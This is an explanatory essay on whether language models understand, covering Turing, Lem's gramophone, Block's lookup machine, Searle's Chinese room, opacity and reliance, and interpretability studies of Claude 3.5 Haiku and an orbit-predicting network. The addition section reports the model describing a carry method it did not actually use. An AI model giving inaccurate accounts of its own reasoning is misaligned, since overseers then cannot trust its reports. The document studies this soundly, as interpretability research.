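# Whether machines that seem to understand do understand, and why people rely on systems they cannot explain

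## The two questions and the terms they need

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the early days of computing over whether a machine understands anything if it gives the answers that a person who understands would give. A second question is why people rely every day on things they could not explain, such as medicines and televisions, and when they are right to do so. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise both questions because their answers often read like those of someone who understands the subject, and nobody can fully explain how the programs arrive at them.

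Suppose a doctor sees a 32-year-old woman who is thirty weeks pregnant and has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and a blood test shows slightly raised liver enzymes. The doctor types these findings into a language model. It replies that they suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy with high blood pressure, and that the doctor should ask about disturbed vision. This reply would look correct to a doctor. Researchers ran a similar test in 2025, when they gave these findings to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and asked for one other symptom to check. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances.

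Does the model understand preeclampsia, or has it only produced words that tend to appear near the words the doctor typed? And must she understand the model before she acts on its answer? Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use a doctor in this position as their main example in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They argue that she cannot avoid asking what the model understands, because any way of sorting trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones reintroduces the concept of understanding under another name. The doctor understands the disease well but not the model. Whether the engineers who built the model understand it is a separate question.

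### Understanding, knowing and being right

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. People show that grasp when they explain the subject, predict what will happen in it and cope with unfamiliar cases. Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities is essential, but most think that understanding takes more than knowing a fact. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, retells a standard example in which a child is told that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows why the fire started but could not explain how faulty wiring starts one. A person can also know a fact in isolation, but cannot understand a subject that way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person knows that it is raining but knows almost nothing about what rain is or when it will stop.

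Understanding comes in degrees, too. A child who can say that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands the orbit well enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. So "does the model understand?" has no yes-or-no answer until someone sets a standard.

The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought that a person can pass on knowledge, but not understanding, simply by telling someone something. Others reply that it depends on what the hearer already knows. The single word "traffic" is enough to make someone understand why a colleague is late. Similarly, the doctor knows enough about the disease that the word "preeclampsia" lets her see at once how the headache, the blood pressure and the liver enzymes are connected, but it gives her no idea how the model reached that diagnosis.

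Being right nearly every time is not understanding either. Philosophers often cite the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot give any grounds for the judgement. We may well say that this person knows the sex of a chick, but it would be odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they cannot explain anything about it. High test scores don't establish understanding either. Queloz and Beckmann point out that an untrustworthy model that relies on superficial cues could get the same score, say 95 per cent, as a trustworthy one on a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for medical diagnosis. A doctor cannot solve this problem by looking only at past cases similar to her patient's, because which cases count as similar depends on what disease the patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out. The objection is strongest for unusual patients.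 For a routine complaint with thousands of near-identical predecessors, the model's score on those earlier cases is good evidence of its reliability, whether or not anything in the model counts as understanding.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide as well. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that a person can have either the feeling or the understanding without the other. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. A fluent answer on a screen can produce the same feeling in its reader. The answer displays *apparent understanding*, which is behaviour that would count as a sign of understanding in a person.

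### Four accounts, one disease

According to the causal accounts that Judea Pearl, James Woodward and others developed, to understand something is to grasp what would happen if one changed it. A model that understood preeclampsia in this sense would give answers that change with treatment as the disease itself would. For instance, it would have to distinguish delivering the baby from merely lowering the mother's blood pressure.

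Alison Hills and de Regt judge understanding mainly by what someone can do. The usual example is a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen and tell how changing one part will affect the rest. The corresponding test for the model is whether it still gives the right diagnosis when the doctor rewords the case, leaves out the headache or describes a patient unlike any in the textbooks.

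Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig hold that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts fit together. By this standard, the model's diagnosis would have to be consistent with the rest of its output about the disease, including its course, complications and treatment. A model that diagnosed preeclampsia but then recommended treatment for gallstones would fail this test even if the diagnosis were correct.

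Philosophers such as Michael Friedman and Daniel Wilkenfeld look for compression, the packing of many cases into one rule. On this view, a model would understand preeclampsia if it had reduced ten thousand case reports to a compact pattern from which it could recover the relevant details, but not if it had only stored the reports and looked up the nearest one. Wei stresses that the compression must keep enough to explain something. For example, "lightning or arson or a power-line fault" covers many forest fires but does not explain any particular one.

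In people these capacities tend to occur together. A doctor who can explain a disease can usually handle an odd case of it, so the choice of account seldom matters in practice. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model can have one of these capacities without the others. A model might do well on the test of connections, which in many versions concerns how statements fit with one another, but badly on the test of causes, which concerns how things in the world depend on one another. Two people who have seen the same answers can then disagree about whether the model understands, even if neither is mistaken about what it did.

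### What a neural network is, and why its weights are not an explanation

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In a *neural network*, many numerical weights determine the program's behaviour, and an automatic procedure sets them by adjusting them on examples. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. It cuts a passage into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each into a list of numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic with billions of weights, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers know the hardware, the sequence of operations and the training goal, but still fail to predict from these what the finished model will be able to do. Printing out every weight would not help, because the same arithmetic describes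 both a good diagnosis and a ludicrous one without distinguishing them. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. The parts of a network are not labelled either, and almost every neuron, one of the small units that combine the numbers, becomes active for a mix of different things. *Interpretability research* is the study of which internal computations in a neural network produce its outputs.

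### Opaque to whom?

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, introduced the term *epistemic opacity* for a difficulty he saw in computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) traces the term to his 2004 work, where a computation is opaque because it has more relevant steps than a person can follow. Humphreys later gave an exact definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Humphreys had in mind computations so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce them in practice.

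Without the word "essentially", opacity is very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of bookbinding, which is opaque to many readers, though this tells us little about books. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) restates the idea in a way that fits the doctor's case better. It counts a process as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in the time available. A process that a specialist could reconstruct in a month is therefore still opaque to a doctor with a patient in front of her.

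It matters who cannot explain a system. A system is *opaque to a user* when that user does not know how it works but someone else does. It is *opaque to everyone* when nobody can currently explain its workings in terms a person can follow. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will offend again, is opaque to people outside the company because it is proprietary. As Doboszewski and Elder note, its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand, so disclosing its workings would solve the problem. Disclosure would not solve it for the doctor's language model, because the model's makers have no full explanation to disclose.

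Calling a system opaque to everyone is a weaker claim than calling it essentially opaque, because it describes only what people know now, which research can change. Even essential opacity may not be permanent. Humphreys allows that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to solve by simulation. An explanation also may not require following every step. When Eric Winsberg calls climate models opaque, he means that modellers do not always know which features account for a model's successes and failures. A network could stop being opaque in that sense without anyone checking every step of its arithmetic.

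### Reliability, reliance and trust

A system's *reliability* is how often its results are right over a stated range of cases. A score on textbook cases does not measure the system's reliability *outside the tested range*, meaning on cases that differ in kind from those its makers used to train or check it. *Reliance* means that a user acts on the system's results without checking each one. *Trust* is reliance together with the belief that the reliance is justified.

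Researchers who study how people use AI also separate conduct from attitude, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. They define trust as an attitude that someone could have towards a system without ever using it, which is a little broader than the definition used here. Reliance can be hard to observe. If the doctor already had preeclampsia in mind and the model agreed, the fact that she treated the patient for it does not show that she relied on the model.

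People can rely on AI systems they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, students described AI as weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One remark was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they show that heavy use is not by itself evidence of trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also cites experimental evidence that task complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI systems but not how much they trust them.

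Philosophers often use "trust" in a richer sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes as reliance "plus some extra factor". On one influential view, that factor is an expectation of goodwill. Unlike mere reliance, trust in this sense can be betrayed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray her. If a language model is like the clock in this respect, the doctor cannot trust it in the richer sense, but she can still believe, rightly or wrongly, that her reliance on it is justified.

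### Four combinations

The doctor could get the same correct diagnosis from any of four kinds of system, because the machine may or may not understand the disease, and someone may or may not understand how it works.

| | Someone can explain how the machine works | Nobody can explain how the machine works |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine understands the disease** | A model whose route from symptoms to diagnosis researchers have traced and found to follow the dependencies that doctors recognise | A model with the same grasp of the disease, whose route nobody has managed to trace |
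| **The machine does not understand the disease** | A scoring program that adds up points for symptoms on a list a doctor wrote | A model that picks up incidental cues in the wording of cases, without anyone having noticed |

The scoring program can be fully explained, yet it understands nothing. Researchers who fully explained a neural network might likewise find only shortcuts. Human doctors have long understood diseases although nobody can say in detail how a brain arrives at a diagnosis, so an unexplained mechanism does not prove that understanding is absent. The columns also concern whether anyone at all can explain a system, and the doctor herself might be unable to explain any of the four.

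Evidence about one question can still bear on the other. The two systems in the right-hand column might have given identical answers in every case so far, and the difference would show only when a patient fell outside the tested range or someone managed to examine the systems' internal workings. Anyone who thinks understanding is a matter of internal organisation, as Queloz and Beckmann do, will want interpretability research to tell the two systems apart, while someone who holds an ability account could be satisfied with a demanding enough set of new cases.

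A system's place among the four cells does not determine how reliable it is. The scoring program could be right about ordinary pregnancies more often than a model with a real but patchy understanding of the disease, and a doctor with an ordinary patient would then do better to rely on the scoring program.

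## Lem's gramophone, Searle's room and right answers without understanding

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by its conversation. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's part.

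Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Language models can now pass the test, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), so it matters more than it used to how much a pass proves. Turing admitted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game. Failure therefore proves little, but he saw no need to worry about that if a machine did well. He also wanted to allow for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

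Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had dismissed machines that merely signal feelings as "an easy contrivance". Turing took him to mean devices such as a record of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He thought nobody would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep up such answers.

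### Lem's gramophone

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a non-fiction book about the future of technology, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a much larger record player. He asked how anyone could find out whether a machine is conscious. An engineer only needs to know whether the machine works, but whether it is conscious matters a good deal to someone about to scrap it. The machine's pleas for its life wouldn't settle the question, because anyone can fit a gramophone with a record of such pleas. Lem read Turing's game as a test of consciousness, which goes further than Turing did. Turing thought consciousness was mysterious but saw no need to solve the mystery before playing the game.

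Lem compared two machines. One is an ordinary digital machine as complex as a brain, with feedback loops and blocks of memory. The other is a gramophone the size of a planet, which holds a hundred trillion recorded answers. The sound of a question sets off the matching recording, and the gramophone understands nothing. Lem asked whether we must call the gramophone conscious too if we judge consciousness by behaviour alone.

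Lem proposed exposing the gramophone with cleverer questions. The interrogator asks over the telephone whether the machine likes jokes, tells it one, and hears laughter. Some time later he asks whether it remembers the joke, and then asks it to retell the joke in its own words. The gramophone fails because none of its single recorded answers depends on what the caller said ten minutes ago. Its designer would have had to record whole conversations, and Lem doubted that the solar system could hold them. The gramophone can also fail when a question is reworded, because it has no way to connect a question about whether yesterday was nice with one about whether the weather was beautiful yesterday. Rewording a patient's case tests a language model in a similar way.

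The designer, his pride hurt, adds a memory for what callers have said. Interrogators find another way to expose the machine and he improves it again, until it has deduction, induction and the ability to recognise the same content in different wordings. Suppose he put each model in a museum and built the next from scratch, until ten thousand stood in a row. Lem could find no point in the row where consciousness began. Model 7,852 could only say that a joke was funny, while model 9,973 could explain why, but many people laugh at jokes they could not explain, and nobody thinks they are unconscious. Lem concluded that the first model has no consciousness, the last has it fully, and those in between have progressively more.

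This gradual answer is easy to accept for understanding, which comes in degrees anyway. Model 9,973 can explain a joke, so it understands jokes better than model 7,852. It is much less clear whether consciousness also comes in degrees, and the row of machines does not establish that it does. The first and last machines can also differ without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight do. Each of Lem's models both behaves better and is better organised internally than the one before, so we cannot tell from the row which change matters.

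### How many conversations there are

The designer does not know in advance which questions a caller will ask, so he has to prepare for all those the caller *could* ask. Lem's hundred trillion recordings may therefore be too few, even though they come to about forty thousand for every second of an eighty-year life and, as he remarked, nobody answers even one trillion questions in a lifetime.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word remark can take (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ forms. Lem's stock of 10¹⁴ covers all 10¹² strings of three words and one in a hundred of the 10¹⁶ strings of four.

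Most of these strings are gibberish. Suppose that on average only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. There are then 10²⁰ sensible remarks of 20 words, still a million times Lem's stock, and 10⁵⁰ jokes of 50 words that the machine might later have to retell. The solar system contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms. Even with one recording on each atom, the designer would run out of atoms once the caller had said more than 57 words, so Lem's guess about the solar system was right.

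Engineers met the same combinatorial explosion in practice. Schüle (2024) notes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ ten-word sequences. Older language models estimated probabilities by counting how often word sequences occurred in a body of text, which typically limited them to a context of about three words. A neural network instead learns a function that also gives probabilities for sequences that never occurred in its training text. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, finds the gramophone reminiscent of today's chatbots, but a chatbot that keeps up a long, unscripted conversation cannot be looking up every reply, as the gramophone does.

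So no feasible machine could pass a demanding conversational test by storage alone, but a machine that passes might still not understand. A crude rule such as "if the user mentions a father, ask about the family" covers an enormous number of sentences and takes almost no memory, and a machine might get by on many such rules. The count also applies only if the interrogator may ask anything. Storage works well on a fixed examination of a few hundred questions, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a language model may do well on a psychological test because the questions and answers were in its training text.

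### Block's machine

Lem's caller catches the gramophone because it stores single answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine without this weakness. The number of different strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is finite. Block imagines a large, well-funded team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

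The machine then searches the list for its replies. When the user types a sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence, B. When the user types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It would pass Lem's test of retelling a joke, because the list contains every joke that anyone could type within the hour, followed by a request to retell it and a suitable retelling.

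Block used this machine to challenge a definition that someone impressed by Turing's game might give, that being intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is just having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity but, in Block's phrase, only "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*.

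Block used a story about chess to answer the objection that his argument changes the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does well against both, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. When we find this out, we stop admiring Jones without changing what we mean by intelligence, because it was always part of the concept that a performance can mislead when it only echoes someone else's. Block also denied that his view would rule out any creature that works differently from us. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because they processed information in a quite different way. His argument excludes one kind of process but doesn't require any particular kind. So a critic who wants to use it against language models has to show that they work by something like copying, not just that they don't work like brains.

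A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's argument is unsound and that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. This view fits Lem's gramophone, whose behaviour shows that it doesn't understand. It is harder to defend for Block's machine, which is built to have a sensible answer to anything the user can type.

There are too many possible conversations for anyone to build Block's machine, but a definition of intelligence that misclassifies an imaginary machine is still wrong. Block observed that a definition of life that made paper clips alive would likewise be wrong, even if its critics had nothing better to offer. The number of conversations does affect what we can infer from behaviour. Since a lookup table of that size cannot exist, a long unscripted conversation is good evidence that something else is producing the replies.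 One can therefore agree with Block that intelligence depends on the process behind the replies and still learn a great deal about that process from behaviour.

### The Chinese room

Block's argument was aimed at one kind of program, but John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program is enough for understanding. He was responding to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but readers know that he didn't, and Schank's programs could give that answer from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle gave the name *strong AI* to the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story. He did not object to using computers only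 as tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. When Chinese symbols come in, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass out, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the rule book a program. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands. From the outside the two sets of answers look equally good, even though he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

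In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* the reasoning takes roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise represents Searle's opponents fairly. They held that understanding depends on the program and not on the hardware, so the same program must produce the same understanding whether a computer runs it or a person carries it out by hand. The second premise rests entirely on the story, and most critics attack either that premise or what Searle infers from it.

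Searle's more general claim was that no amount of working on symbols by their shape, or *syntax*, is enough to grasp their meaning, or *semantics*. A program works only on syntax, so running one is not enough to understand a sentence. When critics objected that understanding comes in degrees, he agreed. He understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, but he put the computer's understanding at exactly zero. On his view, then, none of the ten thousand machines in Lem's museum understands anything if all it does is run a program. Searle did think that some machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, and he thought that an artificial device might too if it had the right physical powers.

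### Three replies

The *systems reply* holds that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man in the room is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

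This answer is weaker than it looks. Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even though the person could not. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese even though he does not. David Cole made the point with questions that Schank's programs were never asked. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone with a different history, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against that. Critics who argue this way say the running program creates a *virtual mind*, which is neither the man nor the whole system.

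Searle found the systems reply absurd. He argued that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program between them were sufficient, a stomach might count as understanding something, since it also processes information at some level of description. The stomach objection is not very strong, because no stomach answers questions about restaurants. But Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the room understands. It only blocks the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", and without that inference Searle's argument is no longer a proof.

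The story may also mislead because its scale is too small. A language model with a billion weights, small by current standards, needs about a billion multiplications for each token it produces. A man who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would spend about thirty-two years on a single token. Intuitions about a man with a rule book are probably a poor guide to a process of that size.

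Defenders of the *robot reply* grant that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose putting it in a robot with cameras, wheels and arms, so that it can learn about hamburgers much as a child does, by seeing and handling them. Searle answered that this already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He also thought the robot body would not help. If the man were inside the robot, with some of the incoming symbols coming from the camera and some of the outgoing ones moving the legs, he would still see only shapes and would not even know that he was in a robot.

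The first half of this answer is correct, because if the cameras are needed, the program alone was never enough. The second half relies on what the man knows, so it is open to the same objection as before. The robot's symbol for hamburger now occurs because hamburgers are in front of the camera, whether or not the man knows it. His ignorance doesn't settle whether this connection gives the symbol a meaning.

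In the *brain-simulator reply*, a program reproduces the firing of every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. According to this reply, if we deny that the program understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Chinese answers come out at the end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what the brain physically does to produce understanding.

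Searle's argument needs an explanation here that his paper never gives. He held that brains understand because of their "causal powers", and that whether other materials could have the same powers is an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But chemists can check for the product of photosynthesis, and Searle named no product of the brain's powers that an observer could look for in the pipes. Pointing out that no pipe understands Chinese does not help him either, because no single nerve cell understands it. Cole, who understands English, imagined that his nerve cells were each conscious and that they mistakenly found it incredible that together they could understand the language.

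The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, which the original argument does not directly support. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program might understand Chinese without feeling anything, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but have no language.

### Dictionaries, octopuses and bears

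In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's difficulty as the *symbol grounding problem*. His example was a person trying to learn Chinese, with no prior knowledge of it, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Every definition leads to more symbols and never to the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that symbols must eventually connect to something outside language, such as perception or action. He defended Searle against the systems reply but has also endorsed a version of the robot reply, so he, unlike Searle, gave engineers an approach to try.

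Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the world the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

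This claim is narrower than Searle's, since it concerns what a system can learn from a certain kind of data, not what programs can do in general. The bear example is also less decisive than it seems, since the octopus has seen only two people's messages and might fail because they had never discussed bears. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about bears, and an octopus that had intercepted that much text could probably send the standard advice. Bender and Koller could still say that it would not know what the advice was about, but they could no longer cite a failed answer as evidence.

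Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning may not require reference to things. On their view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark, and people understand these words mainly through their connections with other words, which a system can learn from text. The reply is strongest for words like "prime number" and less convincing for "hamburger". Someone who knew every connection between that word and others but could not recognise a hamburger on a plate would seem to be missing something. By the previous section's definition of understanding, such a person might still understand a good deal about hamburgers, such as why a customer would refuse to pay for a burned one.

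Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models might be able to refer to things they have never perceived, as people do. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having perceived either, because they belong to a community in which the names have a history of use. If a model is trained on that community's writing, its words might refer to the same things. In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

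The octopus is also a less accurate picture of newer systems, many of which take in images and sound. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a model that can act on a computer may delete a file and then fail when it tries to open it, which connects the word "delete" to something that happens. However, this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, and it changes the weights only if developers later train on it. Harnad could count this as a step towards grounding, while Searle would presumably say that the man in the room has received more symbols.

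### What would count as evidence

Turing would have the doctor whose language model suggested preeclampsia keep questioning it. She could ask why disturbed vision is relevant, or whether the diagnosis would change if the woman were ten weeks pregnant instead of thirty. Turing answered the objection that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks by saying that the same is true of other people, and that we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Lem's request to retell the joke is a harder test of the same kind, and models can still fail such tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would.

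Block would also count good answers to such questions as evidence of understanding, unless the doctor found out that the model had matched her patient to a stored case and repeated a specialist's answers. They would then be evidence of the specialist's understanding.

Searle would not accept any conversation, or even a complete account of the program, as proof that a machine understands. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, and we knew nothing more about it, it would be rational and even irresistible to credit it with a mind. But he thought we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program explained the behaviour. He would accept proof that a machine had causal powers equal to the brain's, but nobody knows which powers those are, so nobody can test for them. The doctor could accept his whole argument and have no new reason to doubt the diagnosis, because Searle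 assumes from the start that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's.

Harnad would ask whether anything connects the model's symbols to patients and blood pressure readings, and Bender and Koller would ask whether it was trained on anything besides text. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, evidence of understanding would be internal representations that relate to one another as medical concepts do. Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that thought experiments cannot settle whether a model has such representations, and that researchers have to examine the model's representations to find out.

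## What is found inside networks that give right answers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that answered the question about the pregnant patient, to find out how it had got from her symptoms to disturbed vision. It might have gone straight from the words in the prompt to words that often appear near them. Or it might have gone from the symptoms to the disease, preeclampsia, which the prompt never named, and from there to further symptoms.

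Because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things, the team, most of them at Anthropic, trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with 30 million replacement units, which they call *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a disease or a city. The team then graphed which features had activated which others as the model produced its answer. In the graph for this patient, features for her pregnancy, blood pressure and other symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for further symptoms of that disease. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active. The answer did depend on something inside the model that stood for preeclampsia. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its most likely suggestion changed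 to asking about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile-duct disorders.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The same team traced how the model completes "36+59=". One group of features handles rough sizes, so features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another group handles only last digits, so features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Children learn a different method at school, which is to add the ones, carry and then add the tens.

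The model needs both paths to get the answer. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85, 95 or 105. Only 95 fits both, because it is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. This works if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. With an estimate of 89, the model would have answered 85, which is wrong by ten.

The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features for rough sizes and last digits as before. They think the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, so its explanation need not match its method. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right.

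This matters for the kind of questioning Turing recommended. If the doctor asks the model why it suggested preeclampsia, her question tests what it can say about the disease. The reply may be medically sound and still not describe how the model reached its suggestion.

The model may still understand addition. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also becomes active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped to predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* had appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A stored list of sums would not carry over to journal volumes in this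 way. On an ability account of understanding, this is evidence that the model understands addition, although it fails any account that requires it to say correctly what it is doing.

### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. He could not explain why they did so. Isaac Newton explained it with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses don't touch:

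F = GMm/r²

Newton's law of gravitation is F = GMm/r², where F is the force between the sun and a planet, M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also found this law.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded each as a sequence of positions, at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position in these sequences. For solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in the positions the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.

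Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by giving it a new task with very little data. A few data points always fit many different rules, so how a learner fills the gaps shows what it assumes. Someone who knows Newton's law can work out the remaining forces from a handful of examples. The researchers trained the network a little further on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

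They repeated the exercise with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas for the network's predictions. None was Newton's. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. By this formula the sun would pull on a planet just as hard at Neptune's distance as at Mercury's. As a comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave another learner the masses, velocities and relative positions directly. Its predictions led the program to the correct law on all five samples.

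The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, which was given only the planets' paths, whereas the other learner was given their masses. The network could infer little about the masses from the paths, because a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration (F/m = GM/r²), and a heavy planet and a light one can follow practically the same path. But a learner that had learned the law and lacked the masses would still predict a weaker pull further from the sun, so the missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

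The network could predict orbits this well without the law behind them because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet kept to its own ellipse. Extending an ellipse requires no notion of force, as Kepler's success shows. On the causal account, understanding means knowing what would happen if one changed something. By that standard the network understands very little about gravity, and its near-perfect score did not show this.

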